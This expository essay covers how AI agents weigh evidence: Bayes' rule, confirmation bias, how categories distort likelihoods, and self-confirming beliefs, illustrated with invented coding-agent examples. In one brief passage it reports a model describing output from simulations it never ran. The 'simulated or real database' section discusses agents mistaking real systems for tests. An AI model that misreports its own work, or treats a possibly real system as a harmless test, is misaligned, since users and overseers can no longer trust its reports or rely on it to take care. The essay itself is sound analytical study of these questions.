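# Self-monitoring and evidence evaluation in AI agents: how an agent's categories affect what it counts as confirmation

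## Agents, observations and what it means for evidence to support a belief

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and decides what to do next. Agents write programs, run experiments and search records, and they sort what they find into categories such as "bug", "noise" or "test". The category affects what a finding appears to prove. Researchers who study evidence evaluation in agents ask when this sorting makes a belief look better supported than it is. Those who study self-monitoring ask how far an agent can catch the problem by checking its own reasoning, confidence and interpretations while it works.

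In an invented example, a coding agent is adding a feature to an online shop when a test that contacts the payment service fails with the message "connection timed out", meaning that the program gave up waiting for a reply. The agent writes in its notes that there is a network problem. Over the next hour it sees three more failures and files each as a network error. It gets a "permission denied" error and reasons that a proxy may be blocking the request. It gets a reply in the wrong format and reasons that the connection may have dropped halfway. A test fails once and passes on the second run, and the agent decides that the connection comes and goes. The notes now list four network errors, and the agent tells the user that the network is at fault. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the real cause could be an expired password or a mistake in the agent's own code, and anyone who had only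 the notes would struggle to find it.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a command line. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a text from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets an answer.

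A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. In Codex, the context includes the model's earlier reasoning as well as the earlier results, and each new version begins with an exact copy of the old one. OpenAI's engineers do this for speed, since the system can then reuse earlier computation. It also matters for evidence, because once the model has written "network problem" in its reasoning, the phrase is still in the context when the model processes the next error, and any later correction is added after the phrase without replacing it.

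A context has limited space, so agents on long jobs write notes to files and read them back later. When the context is nearly full, the software replaces the old text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. In Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes this summary itself. A lighter form of compaction deletes old tool results. Anthropic recommends it as one of the safest forms, reasoning that an agent has little need to see a raw result from deep in its history again.

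One answer is that the agent may have misunderstood it the first time. An observation is what the agent receives from its environment before any interpretation: the words "connection timed out", say, and the thirty seconds that passed before they appeared. A reading is the category the agent assigns to that observation, together with what it takes the observation to show: "network problem, so my code is fine". The loop has several points at which an observation acquires a reading:

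- Before the result arrives, the model has often written down what it expects, in reasoning that sits just above the output. File names and folders also suggest a reading in advance. Anthropic's example is a file called test_utils.py, whose apparent purpose depends on whether it lies among the tests or in the core code.
- When the result arrives, the next stretch of reasoning puts a name to it.
- When the agent writes a note, it usually records the name and leaves out the output.
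- When compaction or deletion removes the output, the reading may be all that remains.

Up to the third point, the agent can still reread the same output and interpret it differently. After the fourth, it may have nothing to reread. Anthropic's developer documentation describes deletion as a method for results that the agent can fetch again, and the method keeps a record that the call took place. That works well for a file on disk, but a timeout is harder to recover because running the command again produces a new observation and doesn't restore the old one. A lead agent can also lose access to the original output when it hands work to sub-agents. A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the lead agent's observation is already another agent's interpretation.

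### What "belief" means for an agent

In a functional sense, the coding agent believes that the network is at fault, in that it states the claim and acts on it as true, for instance by rerunning tests instead of checking its own code. Whether it holds the claim sincerely, or has a mind at all, is a further question on which theories of mind differ. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), theories that define belief by dispositions to behave and think in certain ways imply that language agents can have beliefs, while a psychofunctionalist, who ties belief to the kind of inner organisation that psychology finds in humans, may deny it because these systems are so different inside.

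Much useful work goes on without settling whether AI agents have beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define epistemic agents by what they do, whether or not they can form justified beliefs.

The functional sense of belief is modest, but it might still not apply to a model. If a model gave unrelated answers each time someone reworded a question, or if its decisions had nothing to do with its stated views, attributing beliefs to it would not help us predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models and three kinds of problem: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting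 the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases per problem. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. From one group of answers they inferred a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, then used it to predict the remaining answers.

This worked well for the most capable models. Their predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined, so experimenters can often just ask for one. However, the test covered single decisions rather than long jobs with tools, so it supports the functional sense of belief for agents only indirectly. Beliefs in this sense also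 don't have to be fully consistent as probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not.

A second experiment by Smolin and Wilder bears more directly on agents. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning was in the context. So the belief belongs to the model together with its context. Chalmers also locates what people talk to in the conversation thread. A fresh copy of the coding agent, given the same failing test but none of the notes, might well not blame the network.

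### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How much should the first timeout have moved the agent? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the agent starts with a 25% probability that the network is at fault (the prior), or odds of 1 to 3. The test times out with probability 0.8 if the network is at fault and 0.2 if it is not. If the test times out, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 3, so the new probability (the posterior) is 4/7, or about 57%.

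If the test runs and no timeout appears, the same two numbers give a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. The odds fall to 1 to 12, and the probability drops to 1/13, or about 8%.

| Result of the test | Probability if the network is at fault | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | How probable the result is beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 57% | 35% |
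| No timeout | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 8% | 65% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The probability of a timeout is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, is 0.35 × 57.1% + 0.65 × 7.7% = 25%, which equals the agent's prior.

This holds for any prior and any test. The expected posterior equals the prior, so an agent cannot expect a test to move it towards a particular hypothesis. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, notes that the rule is also called the law of total expectation and stresses that it covers the size of a change as well as its direction. In the example, a timeout is the less likely result and moves the agent up by 32 points, while the more likely result moves it down by only 17. An agent can still expect a test to leave it more certain, as long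 as it does not expect to become more certain of one particular answer.

The rule also explains what went wrong with the test that failed once and then passed. If a timeout is more likely when the network is at fault, then the absence of a timeout is less likely when the network is at fault, because the two probabilities add up to one. So an agent that would have counted either result as evidence for "network problem" has not tested that explanation.

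The factor of 4 measures how strongly the timeout supports the belief, not how probable the belief is afterwards. The same timeout would raise a starting probability of 10% only to 31%. A second timeout justifies another factor of 4 only if it is independent of the first given the cause. An agent that retries the same overloaded server two seconds later and multiplies by 4 again will assign the network explanation a probability of 84% based on what is close to a single piece of evidence.

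*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether language models can do this arithmetic in an artificial world with eight invented classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The model receives the prior, the probabilities and the results so far. Models that had to answer without first reasoning went wrong after a few experiments. With reasoning switched on, they came close to the exact posterior, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, matched an ideal Bayesian calculator through the whole series. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. A harder version required computer simulation to work out the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve it when it was able to run code. Without code, it tended to report output from simulations it had never run, so no observation supported those results.

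The main weak point for a model that can reason is therefore getting the right numbers rather than multiplying them. A working agent has to estimate the 0.8 and the 0.2 itself, by judging how often expired passwords and faulty code each produce the same message. It also has to decide what kind of message it is looking at.

### Confirmation and confirmation bias

An observation confirms a hypothesis when its likelihood ratio is above 1. The first timeout confirmed the network hypothesis, and an agent that became more confident on seeing it did nothing wrong. Confirmation bias is the fault of seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held. Confirmation and confirmation bias are easy to confuse because an unbiased agent also lets its earlier opinion affect its conclusion. In Bayes' rule, that opinion enters once, as the prior odds. An agent counts it twice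 when it reads an ambiguous error as a network error because it already suspects the network, and then treats that reading as new evidence that the network is at fault.

A single case rarely shows which of these has happened, since the suspicion may be correct. Over many cases, we can test for it using the rule about expected posteriors. If updates respond only to evidence, nobody should be able to predict their direction from the starting opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to six models as they reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of scientific papers. A separate model scored how strongly the text leaned at each stage. The researchers then measured how far the starting score predicted the change, with zero as the ideal. The figure was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions,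 so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On contested opinions it averaged about 0.1, which means a model that started ten points higher gained roughly one extra point with each step. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

Good reasoning could also produce such a result, by making first answers more extreme when they are too cautious. On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which counts against that explanation there. The models are old, and the study looked only at reasoning without new results from outside. It therefore shows drift while a model reasons, but doesn't test what happens when an agent misclassifies a tool's output.

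The distinction between observation and reading matters most for that problem. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 apply to the words "connection timed out", not to the entry "network error" in the agent's notes. To judge how strong that entry is as evidence, one would have to know how often the agent would have written it if the network had been working.

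## How categories change what an observation supports

How strongly an entry such as "network error" supports a conclusion depends on what else the agent would have labeled the same way. Philosophers of science have long debated a related question, whether an observation can test a theory if the observer's theories help determine what the observation is. Their arguments were about human scientists, and some apply to language models better than others.

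### Theory-laden observation

The philosopher N. R. Hanson wrote in 1958 that "seeing is a 'theory-laden' undertaking". Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) classes this remark as a weak and rather vague form of the thesis that observation depends on theory. Hanson also made the bolder claim that a layman looking at an X-ray tube cannot see what a physicist sees. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, agreed in 1962 that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see. The psychological argument for this view is that many different arrangements of objects could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, but people usually see just one, which they pick out using their existing beliefs about the world. If those beliefs include scientific theories, two scientists with rival theories may see different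 things in the same experiment, and the result may not settle their dispute.

Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, accepted that perception involves inference but denied that this makes it depend on a person's theories. His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer. Fodor argued that vision makes inferences from a limited set of assumptions and has no access to most of a person's beliefs. Scientists who disagree about physics can therefore see the same result, and can see their own predictions fail. He limited this claim to how things look. People use roughly everything they know when deciding what to believe, which is why nobody who knows the illusion believes the lines differ in length.

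Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that assumptions built into everyone would produce agreement but could still be false. He also argued that practice can change these assumptions, since people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt within weeks. His most important point for agents is that people could attach different concepts to the same sensations even if their senses could not change at all. He imagines a community whose members learn from childhood that hot objects contain a fluid, caloric, under high pressure. When they touch a simmering kettle, they report high caloric pressure as something they observe, unaware of making an inference, even though the theory is false.

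An agent has an advantage over a human perceiver here because its observations arrive as text. The words "connection timed out" stay the same whatever the agent believes, and a person or another agent can check them later if somebody keeps them. The agent's beliefs can still affect how it interprets those words. Fodor contrasts an insulated mechanism for understanding speech with an open one, which can use anything the listener knows and so "tends to hear just what it expects to hear". A language model resembles the open mechanism, since it processes each new output together with the earlier reasoning in its context. The entry "network error" is then much like the report of caloric pressure, because it contains a theory of the cause while appearing only to record what happened.

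*Two Types of Theories* (1995) objects that Churchland doesn't properly separate two ways of changing perception: adopting a theory and undergoing training. The distinction matters for language models too. An agent could delete "network problem" from its notes and still attribute timeouts to the network out of a habit acquired in training.

Testing is still possible. Kosso (1998) points out in *Observation* that an observation may depend on theories other than the one it tests. To read "permission denied" as a refusal by the server, an agent needs to know how servers word their errors, but it does not need to assume that the network is at fault. If it blames a proxy because it already suspects the network, its reading depends on the claim it wants to test.

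### Grue, ravens and failed predictions

The choice of predicate affects what observations support, even when everyone agrees on the observations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't examine it before then and it is blue. If every emerald examined so far is green, every one is also grue. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, the same emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet the second implies that any emerald not examined before the date is blue.

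The argument depends on the premise about instances and on the assumption that nothing in the logical form of "grue" rules it out. The past observations are equally probable under both generalisations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and any preference for "green" has to come from the prior. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that "green", unlike "grue", picks out a natural kind, a grouping on which induction works.

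An agent can run into the same problem when it chooses its categories. Suppose a backup script has run correctly 200 times, always on weekdays. "The script works" and "the script works on weekdays and fails at weekends" fit those runs equally well. Goodman's argument means the agent cannot cite the runs as a reason to prefer either claim, though the two need not be equally probable.

Carl Hempel's raven paradox, from the 1940s, concerns what counts as an instance of a generalization. It rests on two assumptions: a black raven supports "all ravens are black", and whatever supports a statement also supports any logically equivalent one. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so it supports the second statement and therefore also the first. Many Bayesians accept this conclusion but add that the support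 is tiny, because there are far more non-black things than ravens.

The statistician I. J. Good went further, describing a case in which a black raven counts against the claim that all ravens are black. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the claim is false. So an observation can fit a generalisation and still count against it, depending on how probable the observation is under each hypothesis.

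How an agent selects its cases also affects what they support. Suppose it believes that all failures come from the network. It picks fifty tests it knows passed, finds that none of them used the network, and lists them as fifty confirming cases. Since they had all passed, none could have been a counterexample, so they don't support the belief.

When a prediction fails, the agent also has to decide what to blame. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis in physics predicts a result only together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the instruments. If the result doesn't appear, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Quine extended the point to a person's beliefs as a whole. Fodor gives the example of an experimenter who reads reaction times off a clock. If the clock may be broken, it is unclear whether the experimenter has observed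 reaction times at all.

A coding agent whose fix fails a test can always blame the test environment, but being logically possible doesn't make that a good explanation. Suppose the agent gives the fix a 60% chance of being right and the environment, independently, a 90% chance of being sound, and the test passes if and only if both are true. The probability of a failure is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. After a failure, the probability that the fix is right drops to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 13%, while the probability that the environment is sound drops only to 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.46, or 78%. By these estimates, the agent should conclude that the fix is probably wrong. If it blames the environment for every failure and trusts it for every pass, no test can count against the fix.

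### What grouping does to likelihoods

Suppose an agent is checking whether a customer database is simulated or real. Each record it opens has a repeated timestamp, no defects, or a misspelled address. The table below gives invented probabilities for these outcomes, and its last column assumes a 50% prior that the database is simulated.

| Record | Probability if simulated | Probability if real | Likelihood ratio for "simulated" | Posterior for "simulated" |
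|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated timestamp | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 50% |
| Misspelled address | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 25% |
| "Odd" (repeated timestamp or misspelled address) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 50% |

If the agent records only "odd" or "clean", it loses all the information about its question. Both labels have a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million records would not help answer the question.

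The agent does worse if it treats every odd record as a repeated timestamp. It might reason that simulations have glitches and that odd records are glitches, and so multiply its odds of "simulated" by 5 for each one, even for misspelled addresses, which favour "real" by 3 to 1. Ten records from a real database would typically include one repeated timestamp, three clean records and six misspelled addresses. Weighed correctly, they multiply the odds of "simulated" by 5 × (1/3)⁶, which favours "real" by about 146 to 1. The agent's method multiplies those odds by 5⁷, which favours "simulated" by 78,125 to 1.

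The grouping alone doesn't cause this second error. Suppose the agent fixes its categories in advance, so that the same kind of record always gets the same heading, and uses the correct likelihood for each heading. Then it loses evidence but doesn't create any on average, for the following reasons:

1. The probability of a category is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Its likelihood ratio is therefore an average of theirs, weighted by how common each member is within the category if the hypothesis is false. In a real database, one odd record in seven has a repeated timestamp and six have misspelled addresses, so the ratio is 1/7 × 5 + 6/7 × 1/3 = 1. No category can have a stronger ratio than its strongest member.
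2. The posterior for a category is also an average, this time weighted by how probable each member is once the agent knows the category. With a prior of 50%, an odd record has a repeated timestamp with probability 3/7 and a misspelled address with probability 4/7. The posterior is 3/7 × 83.3% + 4/7 × 25% = 50%.
3. Averaging the posteriors over all the categories gives the same result as averaging them over all the individual records, namely the prior. The agent therefore cannot expect the grouping to push it towards "simulated". It does lose accuracy, because averaging pulls strong conclusions towards the middle. If it guessed the more probable answer after one full record, it would be right 70% of the time. With only "odd" or "clean" to go on, it would be right 50% of the time.

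A single observation can still mislead the agent. If the agent grouped repeated timestamps with clean records as "tidy", the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A clean record would count 2 to 1 for "simulated" when it should not count either way, and a repeated timestamp would count 2 to 1 when it should count 5 to 1. These errors offset each other in the expected posterior.

An agent's expected posterior should equal its prior, but using the wrong likelihood breaks this rule. Suppose an agent gives "simulated" a probability of 50% and counts every odd record as 5 to 1 evidence for it. If the chance of finding an odd record is 0.7, the agent will move to 83% with that probability and stay at 50% otherwise, so its expected posterior is 73%. It can predict before it opens the database that it will, on average, move towards "simulated".

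### Readings that depend on the current belief

An agent might use the wrong ratio because it has misjudged how common each kind of record is, and it could correct that error by counting the records. But if its current belief determines how it reads each record, the count will also be biased, and the error will be harder to correct.

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) imagines a friend in Berkeley who says she saw a coyote walk by her house, then says she saw a polar bear. The listener can easily believe the first report and reasonably doubt the second. But dismissing the second as a mistake, and then treating that mistake as further evidence that there are no polar bears nearby, would count the same prior twice.

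*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) gives a mathematical model of this kind of double counting. A person wants to know whether the world is in state A or state B, and receives signals that are either clear (a or b) or ambiguous. In the paper's example, a clear signal matches the true state two times in three, so it favours the state it indicates by 2 to 1. Half the signals are ambiguous, and these are equally common in both states, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them. The person instead reads each one as favouring whichever state seems more probable at the time, remembers only that reading, and updates as though the signal had been clear.

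In the example, two people receive the same three clear a signals, two clear b signals and five ambiguous ones, in the same order. They differ only in their priors:

| Prior for A | Signals as remembered | Final probability of A | Final probability using clear signals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 a, 2 b | 99.5% | 86% |
| 25% | 3 a, 7 b | 2% | 40% |

The evidence slightly favours A, yet one person becomes nearly certain of A and the other of B. The order of the signals also affects the conclusion, which it wouldn't for a perfect reasoner. If the clear b signals come first, someone who leans only slightly towards A can end up favouring B.

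More evidence may not correct a mistaken belief. Suppose the truth is A but the person favours B. They will remember a signal as a only if it is clear and correct. If a share π of signals is ambiguous and clear signals are correct two-thirds of the time, this happens with probability (1 − π) × 2/3. The person can rely on finding the truth eventually if that probability is above one half, which requires π to be below 1/4. Fryer and colleagues prove that when π is above 1/4, beliefs can converge on the wrong state. In the example π is 1/2, so someone who favours the wrong state tends to drift further from the truth.

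In another version of the model, the signals are numerical measurements, and the person shifts each one towards their current estimate before updating on it. If the prior is as uncertain as a single measurement, the starting estimate keeps half the weight forever and the first measurement keeps a sixth. For a Bayesian, both weights would shrink to zero as measurements accumulated.

The habit may be tempting because it helps when someone has to act on an ambiguous signal immediately, since their current belief provides the best guess. Fryer and colleagues show that following that belief is close to optimal for a person who cares mostly about the short run. The harm comes from storing the guess as evidence. The coding agent can reasonably treat a garbled reply as a network fault when deciding what to try next, but it shouldn't then add the reply to its list of network errors. In the model,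 people can also protect themselves by sometimes reading ambiguous signals against their current belief. With the numbers above, they learn the truth in the long run if they follow the belief less than two-thirds of the time.

An agent that knew how its beliefs affect its labels could correct for the effect. Suppose it writes "glitch" for every odd record when it suspects it is in a simulation. Given that suspicion, it can estimate how likely it is to write "glitch" if it is in a simulation and if it is not. The probability is 0.7 either way, so the word is not evidence for either hypothesis. Labels that depend on the agent's beliefs therefore distort how it weighs evidence only when it ignores that dependence.

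Fryer and colleagues also looked for the effect in people. They asked 608 online participants for their views on climate change and the death penalty, gave them six research summaries on each topic (two in favour, two against and two in the middle), and asked what each one showed. Interpretations differed by 0.8 standard deviations between participants at opposite extremes of prior belief. More than half of the participants ended further from the average belief on at least one topic. The researchers concede that a Bayesian with a richer set of background beliefs could behave the same way, so it is unclear how much of the effect is error. This would be easier to find out with a language model, since an experimenter can change one stated belief in the context and keep everything else the same.

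### The perfect replica

An agent can also preserve a belief by changing what the belief means. Suppose the database agent suspects a simulation, finds many realistic misspellings, and concludes that the simulation must be very sophisticated. Taken to the extreme, its hypothesis is that the database is a perfect replica, which would produce each kind of record exactly as often as a real database. The likelihood ratio between "perfect replica" and "real" is then 1 for every record, so the records cannot favour either hypothesis.

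This is easy to miss if a single heading, "simulated", covers both the perfect replica and the crude simulation from the earlier table. Suppose the agent starts with the probabilities in the first column:

| Hypothesis | At the start | After one misspelled address | After many realistic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| Crude simulation | 15% | 5.6% | about 0% |
| Perfect replica | 5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
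| Either kind of simulation | 20% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

The perfect replica becomes slightly more probable, but only because the crude simulation has become less probable. "Real" gains in the same proportion, so it is still 16 times as probable as the replica. The total for "simulated" falls from 20% to about 6%. If the agent rules out the crude simulation and assigns the full 20% to the replica, it ignores evidence against "simulated". If it instead grows more suspicious with every realistic detail, it updates in the wrong direction.

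Strange records don't favour the replica over a real database either. A repeated timestamp is five times as likely in the crude simulation as in a real database, but equally likely in the replica and a real database. Some agents might explain repeated timestamps as glitches and misspelled addresses as signs of sophistication, and so count every defect as evidence for "simulated".

The replica hypothesis could still be true, but any reason to believe it has to come from somewhere other than the records, such as knowledge of how often companies build replicas like this. The agent could also look for a detail that a simulation would get wrong, but that would only test for an imperfect replica. This matters in practice because models have mistaken real systems for simulations. If an agent cannot distinguish the two by their outputs, those outputs give it no reason to treat a possibly real system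 as harmless.

### Why agents need categories, and when to split them

Grouping outputs loses evidence, but an agent that kept every output separate could hardly learn anything, because outputs rarely repeat exactly. Two timeouts, for example, differ in their time, server and request. To estimate how often something happens, the agent has to decide which events count as the same kind. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes Anderson's 1991 proposal that people learn the categories that let them predict the features of objects with the least error.

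*Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) examines how large categories should be when someone predicts each new case from the average of past cases in its category. Narrowing a category makes its cases more alike but may leave too few for a reliable average. The paper concludes that categories should be larger where the outcome varies more among cases that look the same.

Limiting the number of categories most harms judgments about rare kinds of case. In *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, Fryer and Jackson (2008) imagine an employer who has met 90 white and 10 black workers, with half of each group highly skilled. Race and skill together make four types of worker, but the employer has only three categories. The employer groups the workers so that they differ as little as possible from their category's average, then uses that average to predict what new workers will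 be like.

Merging two types with n₁ and n₂ members adds variation of 2n₁n₂h / (n₁ + n₂), where h is the number of attributes on which they differ. Merging the high-skilled and low-skilled black workers adds 2 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 5. Merging low-skilled workers across race adds 2 × 45 × 5 / 50 = 9, and merging all the white workers adds 45. The employer therefore separates white workers by skill and puts all black workers together. The employer then predicts average skill for a highly skilled black worker, even without a hostile motive.

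An agent with few categories could likewise group rare causes of failure together. It might separate timeouts from syntax errors, which it sees daily, but put expired passwords, full disks and wrong system clocks under "other". More experience won't necessarily fix this. Fryer and Jackson prove that if every type becomes ten times as numerous, the same grouping remains optimal. In one of their examples, adding cases of a single type changes the best grouping and leaves that type further from the average of its category. Having fewer categories can even help. With only two, the employer in their model would sort everyone by skill.

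Some of the cited evidence comes from experiments that changed only a label. Researchers sent employers identical résumés under typically white or typically black names, and the résumés with white names were substantially more likely to lead to interviews. Simple dislike of black applicants could also explain that gap, but the gap was wider among more skilled applicants. The categorical model predicts this because judging applicants by their group's average understates the skill of the most skilled ones the most.

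*A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account of human choice, in which how people categorise a problem determines which features they attend to. Irrelevant context can therefore alter a decision by changing the category, while new data may have no effect if the category stays the same. In rule-discovery tasks, relabelling can also affect which tests people try.

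Whether an agent should split a category depends on what it wants to predict. The employer in Fryer and Jackson's example would do better to sort mainly by skill if predicting skill mattered more than 1.8 times as much as predicting race. An agent weighing evidence can group outputs that have the same likelihood ratio without losing any information about the hypotheses it is comparing. Repeated timestamps and misspelled addresses have ratios of 5 and 1/3, so the agent needs to separate them if it wants to know whether the database is simulated. It can keep them together if it only has to count damaged records.

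An agent that splits a category also needs enough cases to estimate a separate ratio for each new category, and it should test the split on records it didn't use when choosing it. Otherwise, it could create an exception for every unwelcome result. The agent can make the split only if it still has the original records, because an entry that just reads "odd" doesn't show which defect the record had.

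## When a belief produces its own support

An agent that interprets each error in light of its current belief will fill its notes with entries that agree with that belief. Its notes can fill with such entries even if it interprets every error correctly, because beliefs also affect what an agent does and therefore what it observes. A belief is self-confirming if it affects the agent's evidence in a way that makes the belief appear supported whether or not it is true.

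A long list of supporting entries is weak evidence for a belief if the agent would record support almost as often when the belief is false as when it is true. This can happen when the agent misreads contrary evidence, never takes the actions that would produce it, acts in a way that makes the belief true, or counts one observation several times.

### Misreading contrary evidence

In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) model an agent trying to learn which of two hypotheses is true. The agent considers them equally likely at first, then receives independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. Once it leans towards one hypothesis, it reads every supporting signal correctly, but with probability q it misreads a contrary signal as a supporting one. Unaware of this, it applies Bayes' rule to the signals it thinks it received. This agent misreads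 clear signals, whereas the people in Fryer and colleagues' model made errors only on ambiguous ones.

Suppose θ is 0.6, q is 0.5 and the agent favours the wrong hypothesis. Four signals in ten point to that hypothesis, and the agent reads them correctly. Six in ten point the other way, and it misreads half of them. It therefore perceives support with probability

(1 − θ) + qθ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

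If the agent favours the right hypothesis, it perceives a confirmation with probability 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The true likelihood ratio of a perceived confirmation is therefore 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, but the agent counts it as 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Perceived objections keep their full strength because the agent never invents them. Anyone who knew about the bias would need about three of the agent's confirmations to offset one of its objections.

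A mistaken agent drifts further from the truth if it perceives support more than half the time. This gives a threshold for q:

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2, which rearranges to q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

The threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17, when signals are 60% accurate, and 1/4 when they are accurate two-thirds of the time. Fryer and colleagues found the same figure of 1/4 for the share of ambiguous signals. The two models agree because in both, a mistaken agent records the truth only when it receives a correct signal and does not misread it.

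Rabin and Schrag prove that an agent at or below the threshold eventually becomes nearly certain of the truth. Above it, there is a positive probability that the agent becomes nearly certain of the false hypothesis and never recovers, however many signals it receives. For signals that are 60% accurate, the probabilities are as follows:

| q | Perceived support when the agent is wrong | Lasting error from a neutral start | Lasting error if the agent starts one signal towards the wrong side |
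|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 18% | 32% |
| 0.33 | 60% | 26% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 34% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 85% | 38% | 89% |

The 34% comes from treating the agent's belief as a random walk. The first signal misleads the agent with probability 0.4. If it does, the agent later returns to neutral with probability 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, and otherwise stays wrong. If the first signal is right, the agent returns to neutral with probability 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. Returning to neutral restarts the process, so the probability P of lasting error satisfies P = 0.4 × 0.57 + (0.4 × 0.43 + 0.6 × 0.25) × P, which gives 34%.

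Weak signals make the problem worse, because the threshold falls towards zero as accuracy falls towards 50%. With signals that are 55% accurate and q of one third, an agent that starts 60% confident in a false hypothesis has a 79% chance of keeping it forever. Many of the errors a coding agent sees are weak signals, because different faults produce the same message.

The agent's records can even favour the less likely hypothesis. Suppose signals are 75% accurate and q is 0.95, and the agent has recorded four signals for A and three for B. It puts the odds of A at 3 to 1, but someone who knew about the bias would put them at 0.63 to 1, making B more likely. Such cases are rare with those numbers, but with θ of 0.6 and q of 0.5, the agent has a 27% chance of holding, after 50 signals, a belief that an informed observer would consider probably false. Even so, the agent's favoured hypothesis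 is right more often than not. The agent is overconfident on average, but it tends to be underconfident just after changing its mind, because it has misread some of the evidence for its new view.

Rabin and Schrag expected similar results if the agent simply overlooked contrary signals, with probability q. The threshold for drifting the wrong way is higher then. A mistaken agent would record support with probability 1 − θ and opposition with probability (1 − q)θ, so it would drift the wrong way only if q exceeded 2 − 1/θ. For signals that are 60% accurate, that threshold is one third.

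The model assumes that agents misread evidence and doesn't explain why, but an experiment suggests that people do misread it. Rabin and Schrag describe a 1983 study by Darley and Gross, who showed students a girl in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood and asked them to estimate her reading level. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.39 of a school grade. Other students also watched a video of the girl answering questions with mixed success. The video was the same for both neighbourhoods, but it widened the gap between the estimates to 0.96 of a grade.

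### Evidence the agent never collects

Suppose an agent can download software from server A or server B. It knows from experience that A works 60% of the time. It believes that B works 30% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. The agent always uses A, and its results match its expectations. Those results are equally probable whether B is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't support the belief about B. Because the agent never uses B, it also never gets evidence against that belief. The belief will look well supported if the agent takes its steady record with A as proof that avoiding B was wise.

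Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, 1993). Each player responds optimally to beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, so players who repeat the game never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) points out that they may still be wrong about how their opponents would respond to a different move. The agent with two servers is in a one-player version of this equilibrium.

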